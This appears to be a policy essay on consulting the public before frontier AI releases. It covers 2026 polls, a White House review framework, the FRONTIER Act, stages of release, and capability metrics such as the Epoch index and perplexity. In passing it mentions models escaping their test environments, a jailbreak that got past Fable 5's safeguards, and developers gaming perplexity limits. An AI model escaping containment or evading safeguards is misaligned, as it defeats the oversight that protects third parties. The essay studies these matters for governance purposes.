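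Amodei had insisted that AI must be "governed by legitimate democratic processes". Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that such a process would start with whether to build the technology at all, and that nobody had voted for it. He also pointed to Amodei's timing. Amodei had said that legislatures were too slow to help write Claude's constitution today, and that joint oversight by democratic governments would be "the work of years". He had also described political institutions as very slow in a June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But he thinks that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027, so the public might get its say only after the main decisions have been made. Amodei is cautious because he thinks a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company could. That is a good reason to involve several governments, but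 it does not explain why the public should wait.

Karpf wants government enforcement, and Lovely wants a choice about whether to build the technology. They support only the claim that companies should not decide alone, since neither asks for a consultation before each major release.

Official review is probably the strongest alternative to consultation. The AI Policy Institute (2026), an advocacy group, reported that by June 2026 the US government was working with major companies to let government experts test the most advanced models before release. The tests were to cover national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These experts answer to an elected government and can see evidence that would be dangerous to publish, but their tests cannot settle how much help it is acceptable for a model to give an attacker.

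Himmelreich would make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic and leave direct participation as it is. Notice and comment looks like one way to make those parts more democratic. A government could keep official review and consult the public on the limits reviewers apply. Himmelreich might object less to this than to broad participation.

### The cost of asking

Himmelreich also objects that participation takes a lot of resources, which leads to injustices. Hearings favour people with free time, so a procedure meant to share power can give more of it to those who already have plenty. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight common arguments against democratising AI are plausible at first sight but mistaken, and they warn against dismissing the idea too early. Even if they are right, a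 particular consultation may still take more resources than it is worth.

Delay is the most serious drawback of consultation, because the people it harms have not agreed to it, just as the victims of an AI-enabled cyberattack have not agreed to the model's release. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a new model would help find a treatment that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a 60-day consultation delayed the treatment by 60 days, about 1,600 more people would die.

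But few releases save lives from the first day, and a developer could give medical researchers access while the consultation ran. It could also train its next model during that time, so each model would reach the public 60 days later than it otherwise would, but the delays would not accumulate. Patients could also take part in the consultation, and at present they have no more say over a release than anyone else. Still, the objection makes it hard to justify a consultation on every release, because the benefit has to outweigh the wait, which is plausible only when the risk is serious.

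### What the polls can show

Polls are relevant to the premises about whether people have agreed to the risks and whether they feel that anyone represents them. Hendrix gives the wording of five American polls from 2026.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | Too quickly 71%, about right 21%, too slowly 1% |
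| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, not fast enough 8% |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should AI companies stop or slow down developing powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30%, slow down 47%, current pace 14%, faster 5% |
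| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US companies do about the speed of AI research and development? | Stop 12%, slow down 43%, current pace 37%, speed up 7% |
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | Too quickly 59%, about right 33%, too slowly 6% |

Quinnipiac and CBS asked similar questions about a week apart, but 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop or slow down, compared with 55% of CBS's. A campaigner could quote either figure accurately and give a very different impression of public opinion. The margins of error, 3.5 and 2.5 points, are far too small to explain the gap. Part of it probably comes from Quinnipiac's wording, which gave safety as a reason to slow down and said the delay would end once someone had evaluated that safety.

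Polls on testing have a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Almost three quarters favoured an option that Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, summarises as regulation "like pharmaceuticals", with extensive testing before deployment. The comparison with medicines may have made regulation sound more familiar, and the institute campaigns for strict rules.

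The AI Policy Institute also campaigns for regulation, but most of the policy questions in its poll paired each option with the strongest objection to it. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that the 1,007 likely voters polled on 10 and 11 June 2026 preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. The poll is more convincing than one that presents only one side, although its respondents came from online panels that people choose to join.

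People are less sure who should be in charge. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to racing ahead of countries like China, but agreed little on who should regulate AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. This supports the premise that elections do not give people an adequate say. So does the poll Gold reported, in which voters of both parties wanted the public to decide the future of AI, although a new group founded by Bores commissioned that poll and campaigns for the public to have that role.

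These figures make it hard to argue that Americans have quietly agreed to the current pace. But no pollster in the table asked about consultation before release, and a poll cannot establish a right to be consulted. Even if most people were happy to leave AI to the companies, the minority at risk might still have that right. The polls also surveyed only Americans, although the people at risk live all over the world.

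### From consultation to consent

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, goes much further by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

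A duty to consult lets a developer go ahead over the public's objections, but the Statement requires the public's consent. Its prohibition stays in place if people object or cannot make up their minds. The prohibition also applies earlier, to development instead of release.

The five premises support giving the public a say, but not a veto. A veto would require a further premise, that some risks are so grave that nobody may impose them without agreement. This is quite plausible for a risk of human extinction. A surgeon must get the patient's consent before an operation, and listening carefully to objections is not enough. But a surgeon has one patient, while a developer of superintelligence would need the consent of billions. If 70% agreed and the release went ahead, the other 30% would face a danger they had refused, but if everyone had to agree, one person could block the technology forever.

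The Statement does not specify how much support is enough, in which countries, or who should measure it. Polls could not easily settle this, because their results depend so much on wording. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The survey found that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The other 95% included everyone who gave any other answer, so the figure is weak evidence of how many would have rejected a well-regulated race.

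Signatories describe the demand differently. Hardin quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that it is not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, not a temporary pause. The demand is for a ban with conditions for lifting it, so the ban could turn out to be temporary or permanent.

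A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would instead prohibit superintelligence permanently, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, after which advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. The bill has little chance of passing in the current Congress.

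### Which increases the argument covers

For most improvements, the premises are false. A model that writes better poems, answers faster or costs less puts few people at risk besides its users, who can judge it themselves. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, argues that in an ideal world there would be no limit on who takes part in democratic decisions, but there should still be limits on what they decide. A trigger for consultation needs a similar limit, because each unnecessary consultation delays something useful and uses up people's patience.

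An increase in capability matters if it creates a serious new risk for third parties. The first model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would count, while one that only matched a rival already on sale mostly would not. The size of the improvement on general tests is a poor guide to this risk. A model could gain 20 points on exam questions without endangering anyone, while a much smaller gain might let it complete a cyberattack that its predecessor could only get halfway through.

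A new risk does not always call for a new consultation. If nearly everyone agrees that a danger is unacceptable, the law can forbid the release without one. A model also needs no new consultation if it stays within limits that the public has already helped set for its class.

Lost jobs are harder to classify. The workers a model replaces have not agreed to it, and Lovely doubts that any public would vote to build a technology designed to replace its labour. But companies do not normally need permission to compete, and job losses result from many models and many employers' decisions. Attributing them to one release in advance would be very difficult, so a consultation on general economic policy probably suits this risk better than a trigger for individual models.

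## What counts as release

A rule that requires consultation before release has to define when release happens, because companies now tend to give people access to frontier models in stages. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave new models to a few selected organisations first and to everyone else weeks or months later. If release means giving a model to anyone outside the company, the consultation has to finish before the first partner gets access. If it means the public launch, the consultation can run while partners are using the model.

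### Five stages

| Stage | Who can use the model | Harm already possible | Can the developer undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff and automated systems | Break-ins by the model itself, misuse by staff, theft of the weights | It can shut the model down but cannot reverse a break-in |
| Access for chosen partners | A short list of organisations | The same, plus misuse or leaks at a partner | Yes, though partners keep what they have learned |
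| Paid access through an interface | Customers whose software sends requests to the developer's servers | Misuse by customers who get past the safeguards | Yes, for one account or for all |
| General availability | Anyone, usually through an app | The same misuse on a much larger scale | Yes, at the cost of everyone who relies on the model |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Misuse without the developer's filters or monitoring | No |

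A model can harm outsiders while only its developer is using it, as happened in 2026 when models got out of their test environments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four such cases at Anthropic alone.

Giving a model to chosen partners adds few users, but somebody has to choose them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which officials give the newest models to the Republican National Committee before an election and withhold them from the Democratic National Committee. Early access is clearly valuable. A partner that used a model to find flaws in widely used software would still know about those flaws after its access ended.

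A model offered through a paid interface stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor requests, block accounts or withdraw the model. The developer keeps the same control when it opens access to everyone. An interface that accepts anyone with a credit card is hardly different from general availability, and developers could easily avoid a rule that treated it as a limited trial.

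Withdrawing a model does not undo all the effects of its release. Criminals keep the data they stole with its help, and a competitor can train another model on the answers it collected. But the developer loses control of the model itself only if the weights are open. People can then run their own copies without filters, retrain them and pass them on, and nobody can recall those copies.

The case for public consultation is therefore strongest before a company releases a model's weights openly. It is weaker before a small trial with partners, as long as the trial does not commit the company to a wider launch.

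### From Mythos Preview to GPT-5.6

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and limited access to a handful of organisations. The announcement prompted the White House to draft an executive order. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier version proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. The White House scrapped it in May, and President Trump signed a weaker order on 2 June.

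The signed text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to select "trusted partners" for early use.

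The order gives officials access to a model for up to 30 days before the company plans to release it to "other trusted partners". News reports described this as up to 30 days before public release, but the public gets the model after the partners do, and the order does not limit how long the partners' stage may last. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that gave officials one day would comply. A company that gave them no access would also comply, because the order states that its section on frontier models authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance.

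This arrangement has a measured quantity and a threshold, as a trigger would, but crossing the threshold makes nothing compulsory. The threshold is also secret, so only a few people can check whether a new model has crossed it. It could trigger a public consultation only if officials at least announced that a model had crossed it.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went further when the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which in effect suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026), another company had discovered a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and had alerted officials who had not been involved in the model's earlier safety tests. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the controls to talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials. The government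 eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had made the model safe.

Consulting the public before the suspension would have made little sense, because officials can't wait 30 days for comments when attackers may be able to get past a public model's safeguards. The decision to restore access was less urgent, and officials could at least have published their reasons for it. A warning from one company was enough to close the model to everyone, while the people who lost access and the people at risk had no comparable way to reach the officials in charge.

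Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff about the request on 24 June. The government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. The request came out of conversations with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. When the preview began on 26 June, OpenAI's announcement confirmed that the government had asked for it, but used a little milder language, describing the partners' participation only as "shared with" the government. Altman publicly called the change "bad news", since OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The administration approved a broad launch on about 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

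The preview lasted 13 days, less than half of even a 30-day comment period. A short consultation would probably have fit in the longer gap between Mythos Preview and its public version. Releasing a model to partners first can therefore give the public time to respond without adding delay, but only if the company or the government announces at the start that a wider release is under consideration.

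The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only. The order states that it does not create a licence. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the government used export controls, not the order, to take Fable 5 off the market. OpenAI agreed to its limited preview two weeks after seeing this happen to a competitor. The Center, a harsh critic of the administration, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one president can decide such things in secret, without clear authority from Congress.

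### A framework the public could not read

The White House said it had finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as Forlini reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The three leading developers could therefore respond to the draft before it was final, which is much of what notice and comment would have given everyone, but the public received neither the draft nor the final text.

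What is publicly known about the framework comes mostly from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them once a developer has released them. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, where employees would have limited access and detailed logs would record who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This makes sense for testing, because results from an early version may not apply to the finished one. But the review then begins when the company is nearly ready to launch, and a consultation that waited for the results would begin even later.

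On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Besides the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the signatories of its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also objected that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers.

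The letter asked for transparency and more public discussion, but not for a right to comment on individual releases. Publishing the framework would therefore have been disclosure rather than consultation. It would still have helped, because it is hard to object to a procedure without having read it.

The White House held that some of the tests involve classified information, and it saw no duty to publish the rest. TechRadar quotes an official as saying that even when things are unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

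The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, then sued for it, and received 132 pages in September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that almost all of the useful content was blacked out. On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld a further 60 pages in full, despite the administration's September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

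Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one of the withheld records is a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it partly under an exemption for classified information. This is odd, because The Next Web had reported in August that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework itself was not. In early November, the government was still refusing to release the text. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress's article, noted in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether companies could share covered models with foreign governments.

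### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would put more of this in public law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. It was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The bill uses the word "deploy" rather than "release". Under its definition, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model does not count. So giving a bank a new model to look for security holes in its own software would count as deployment, but giving a laboratory the same model to test for dangerous abilities would not.

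The bill also allows one model to have several releases. A developer makes a "substantial modification" when it significantly changes how it deploys a model and the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill's examples include publishing the weights and letting customers train the model further. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

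The developer would have to publish a report with its risk assessments and their results before or at the same time as each new deployment or substantial modification. The report would also have to give people a way to contact the developer. But the developer could publish it on the day of the launch and would not have to answer anybody. If security or national security required a confidential deployment, the developer could send the report to the government and publish it only when it released the model more widely. People might then learn that partners had been using the model only after that stage had ended.

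The public would have more influence on the general rules. The Commerce Department would have to use notice and comment for its regulations, including those that set minimum standards for safety frameworks and define which modifications are substantial. This would be a real consultation on how to treat all frontier models, and it could settle many disputes before any particular release.

The bill would still require a difficult value judgement, because it treats the control of catastrophic risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. Licensed private auditors would assess whether the largest developers had achieved this. Commenters could influence the standards the auditors use, but would have no part in applying them to a model. The bill would also stop states from adding requirements that developers disclose test results or undergo audits. A state law requiring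 consultation would need some disclosure of this kind, so the bill might well block it.

In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one up to 90, with renewals. The developer, but not the public, could have a hearing. The Secretary would have to publish each final order with its reasons, and explain publicly why an order had ended early, subject to redactions. These orders would become the government's only lawful means of restricting a model on that ground, which would presumably prevent another directive like the one against Fable 5. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. Without a decision at that point, the public would also have nothing to comment on.

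On 29 September, two months after the bill, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, a separate internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives their reports. None of the layers includes the public, and the outside auditor's findings go to the company's own board. Between April and September, officials went from watching Anthropic choose its partners to approving OpenAI's customers, but the public gained no formal role in these decisions.

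### Models that never leave the company

A duty to consult before release would not apply to a model used only inside a company, however dangerous the model was to outsiders. It might even encourage companies to withhold their strongest models from release while still using them internally for research and software development.

Requiring consultation before internal use would be difficult, though. A company has to run a model to find out what it can do, so at first it would have little to tell the public. Models also change so often during development that the version people commented on might no longer exist by the time they received an answer.

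It would be more practical to consult the public in advance on general rules for internal use, such as how securely a company must seal off its test environments and which abilities call for an outside inspection. The FRONTIER Act would allow some of this, because anyone could comment on its regulations on safety frameworks, which would have to address how a large developer decides whether to use a model internally. Large developers would also send the government summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries would be confidential.

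### New safeguards, same abilities

Fable 5 had the same abilities on 12 June as the day before, but someone had found a way past its safeguards and told the government. No company had decided to release anything, so a duty to consult before a release decision would not have applied. When someone discovers a bypass like this, officials need the power to act quickly, and they should explain their reasons publicly afterwards.

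A company's own decision to loosen safeguards is different. Suppose a company consults the public on a model that refuses to help with cyberattacks, launches it, and removes the refusals a month later. Tests of the underlying model would show no increase in capability, but many more people could now use a dangerous ability. The same would happen if a company gave everyone a version it had reserved for vetted organisations. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, are a single model with different safeguards.

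A consultation rule could deal with this by measuring what people can do with a model while its safeguards are on. Removing a safeguard could then count as an increase. The FRONTIER Act's list of substantial modifications does not mention safeguards, but the list only gives examples, so the regulations could cover safeguards too.

A change to a model's safeguards should count as a release only if it gives outsiders a seriously dangerous ability that the old safeguards kept from them. Companies often adjust filters that block harmless requests, such as questions about how locks work. Minor adjustments like these should not require consultation.

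### Open models that catch up

Publishing a model's weights can create a new risk even if the model is no more capable than one already available. Suppose officials review a closed model in June, and another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model in December. The company that runs the closed model filters requests, and it can close accounts or withdraw the model. The open model has none of these protections, so it may need consultation even though people can already get the same help from the closed one.

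Under the reported framework, the open model would not be reviewed. There are some good reasons to treat open models leniently. Researchers and small companies depend on them, and the US government has little power to stop a developer abroad from publishing one. Some attacks that would have worked in June might also fail by December, because the June order created a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure find software flaws and distribute repairs. But that depends on how quickly people install the repairs, and the repairs would not stop a model from helping someone make biological weapons.

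Officials could also use the months in between to consult the public. Once a closed model has a dangerous ability, developers of open models will probably reach it too. Officials could then ask under what conditions anyone should publish the weights of a model with that ability, without waiting for a particular model to appear. A foreign developer might ignore the result, but an American one would know the conditions before deciding whether to publish.

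## What counts as an increase in capability

Once lawmakers have defined release, they still have to decide how large an increase in capability should require public consultation. To measure the increase, officials need a baseline, which is the model or score they compare the new model with. Two people who agree that big increases deserve a consultation can still disagree about most releases if they have different baselines in mind.

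### Five meanings of "increase"

The simplest definition of an increase is that a model has reached a fixed level of capability. Consultation is compulsory for any model above that threshold, whoever made it and whatever came before. US officials seem to have thought this way when they asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026. An unnamed source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) explained that the model had "Mythos-like" capability, so it got special treatment for matching a competitor's model. A fixed threshold treats companies equally, but it goes out of date. If officials had set it in November 2025 at the level of Gemini 3 Pro, then a leading model, it would now cover every new frontier model and many models well behind the frontier.

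An increase can also be measured against the developer's own previous model. The developer has both models and can compare them, but the size of the increase depends on whether the baseline includes models released only to selected users. Anthropic announced that Fable 5 exceeded any model it had "ever made generally available". It had already given a few organisations Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, so the jump was much larger for the public than for those partners. This baseline also penalises companies that are catching up, since going from a poor model to an average one is a large jump that creates no new danger. A company releasing its first model has no baseline. Progress also speeds up at different times at different companies. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in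 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025.

If the baseline is the best model anyone has released, only companies that advance the frontier have to consult. This is reasonable if people have already adjusted to the previous best model. But the public can't see how far ahead the unreleased models are. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic has mentioned an internal model scoring 186.3 on its own capability index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. Releasing that model next would be a jump of about seven points, but releasing a model halfway between first would split it into two jumps of about three and a half.

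A fourth meaning is a new kind of ability, such as being the first model to complete a whole cyberattack unaided. Abilities usually emerge gradually, so officials would have to decide whether a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts has the ability. They would also need to know which abilities to test for. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities soon but admits that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

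The last meaning is added risk given what is already available, which compares the world with the release to the world without it. This meaning best fits the argument for consultation, but it is the hardest to measure because someone has to estimate what attackers would have done otherwise. Small additions can also accumulate unnoticed. Suppose a rule requires consultation when a release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by half a percentage point. Ten releases that each raise it by a tenth of a point would together add a full percentage point, and none of them would require consultation.

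The table applies the five meanings to four imaginary releases. It assumes that the leading models are already above the fixed line.

| Release | Absolute level | Jump over developer's last model | Jump over best released model | New kind of ability | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lagging company catches up, with good safeguards | Yes | Yes | No | No | Little |
| The leader's next model is far better at exams and essays | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Little |
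| The leader's next model barely scores higher but can complete an attack no earlier model could | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company publishes the weights of a model as good as its rivals' closed ones | Yes | Depends on its last model | No | No | Yes |

Both kinds of jump work worst in the third case, which is probably where people would most want a say. They are still tempting because officials can calculate a jump from two published scores.

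### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known score of this kind is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It combines many benchmarks into a single scale by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so a model earns more for doing well on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. The index can compare models that did not all take the same tests, and the scale can continue when old tests become too easy. But a point on the index is not a natural unit, so a ten-point increase can't be assumed to be twice as dangerous as a five-point one.

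Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the best model released before it, which scored 169. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, five points is a little over four months of progress, and ten points is between eight and nine months.

A gap of five points is not much larger than the uncertainty in the scores. The data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* give Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Scores of existing models also change. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had Fable 5.1 at 166, and by November Astra's score was 169. Comparing Fable 5.2's score with Lee's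 earlier score for Astra would give a jump of eight points instead of five. A rule based on the index would therefore need to require officials to score both models at the same time, on the same set of tests.

A single score also does not show what a model is good at. In Lee's analysis, Astra led the overall index and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. High scores do not guarantee competence at ordinary work either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard expected of an employee.

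### How small steps add up

Suppose a rule requires consultation on any model that scores at least ten points above the best released model. The best released model scores 169, and companies then release models that score 174, 179, 184 and 189. The rule never applies, because each model scores only five points above the one before, although the last scores 20 points above the 169 model. Environmental law has a similar problem with builders who split a project to avoid review.

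The solution is to measure each new model against the last one the public was consulted about. If that model scored 169, a model at 174 requires no consultation, but the next model, at 179, requires one because it is ten points above the baseline. The baseline then moves up to 179, and the next consultation is required at 189.

At 14 points a year, steps of five points mean 2.8 new best models a year. The first rule still never fires. The second fires on every other model, or 1.4 times a year, which is about once every eight and a half months. The same calculation works for other step sizes:

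| Points per step | New best models per year | Consultations per year, measured from the best released model | Consultations per year, measured from the last model consulted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first rule, companies can avoid consultation completely by increasing capability in smaller steps. Small steps have some merit, since Anderljung and colleagues advised developers to avoid large jumps between generations. But following this advice should not let a company exclude the public from every decision. Step size matters much less under the second rule.

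These frequencies depend on how fast scores rise. Fable 5.2 scored 20 points more than Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about a year earlier. If progress continued at that pace in five-point steps, the second rule would require two consultations a year. The choice between one baseline for the whole industry and one for each company matters even more. If four companies each advanced 14 points a year in five-point steps and each had its own baseline, there would be five or six consultations a year.

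A shared baseline also has a drawback. Suppose the last consultation was at 169 and one company releases a model at 178. A rival with a model at 179 would reach the threshold and have to consult the public, although its model is only one point better than the one already on sale. Companies would compete to stay just below the threshold and let someone else cross it.

Officials could avoid this by consulting on the class of models above the threshold instead of on the first model to reach it, and they could start before any model does. If the best score were three points below the threshold and rising 14 points a year, it would reach the threshold in about 11 weeks, which is long enough for a 60-day comment period but not for a much longer procedure. A sudden jump could still put a model above the threshold before the consultation ends, so the rule would have to specify whether the first company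 to cross it has to wait.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity is the geometric mean of the inverses of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If the model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity would be the geometric mean of 2 and 8, which is 4. On average, it was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or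 pretraining loss.

Pachocki proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would promise not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed perplexity as OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. The same limits could also trigger public consultation whenever the industry approached one. The public could then have a say on whether to go past it, which would give society a way to make the decision that Altman and Brockman assign to it.

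Perplexity has the advantage that a developer can measure it as soon as pre-training ends, before finishing the model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in the reply *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Officials could therefore start preparing a consultation while the developer was still refining the model.

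But the measure would have been a poor guide to past progress. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since. A rule triggered by each fall of 0.05 would have applied about once every 27 months in the first period and about every four months in the second. Yet models improved greatly in the first period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's pre-training scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all the progress came from post-training and longer reasoning. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already made a similar criticism of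 laws based on the scale of pre-training.

The first of three drawbacks of a perplexity limit in Kaplan's reply of 4 December is that pretraining loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), adds Kaplan's comparison with GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. A perplexity limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

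In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress perplexity misses. Among open-weight reasoning models, index scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best open models' scores (likely range 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it did, a model could gain about seven index points a year at the current trend with no improvement in perplexity.

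Kaplan's second drawback is that companies could easily game the measure by changing their training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models behave in ways nobody intended.

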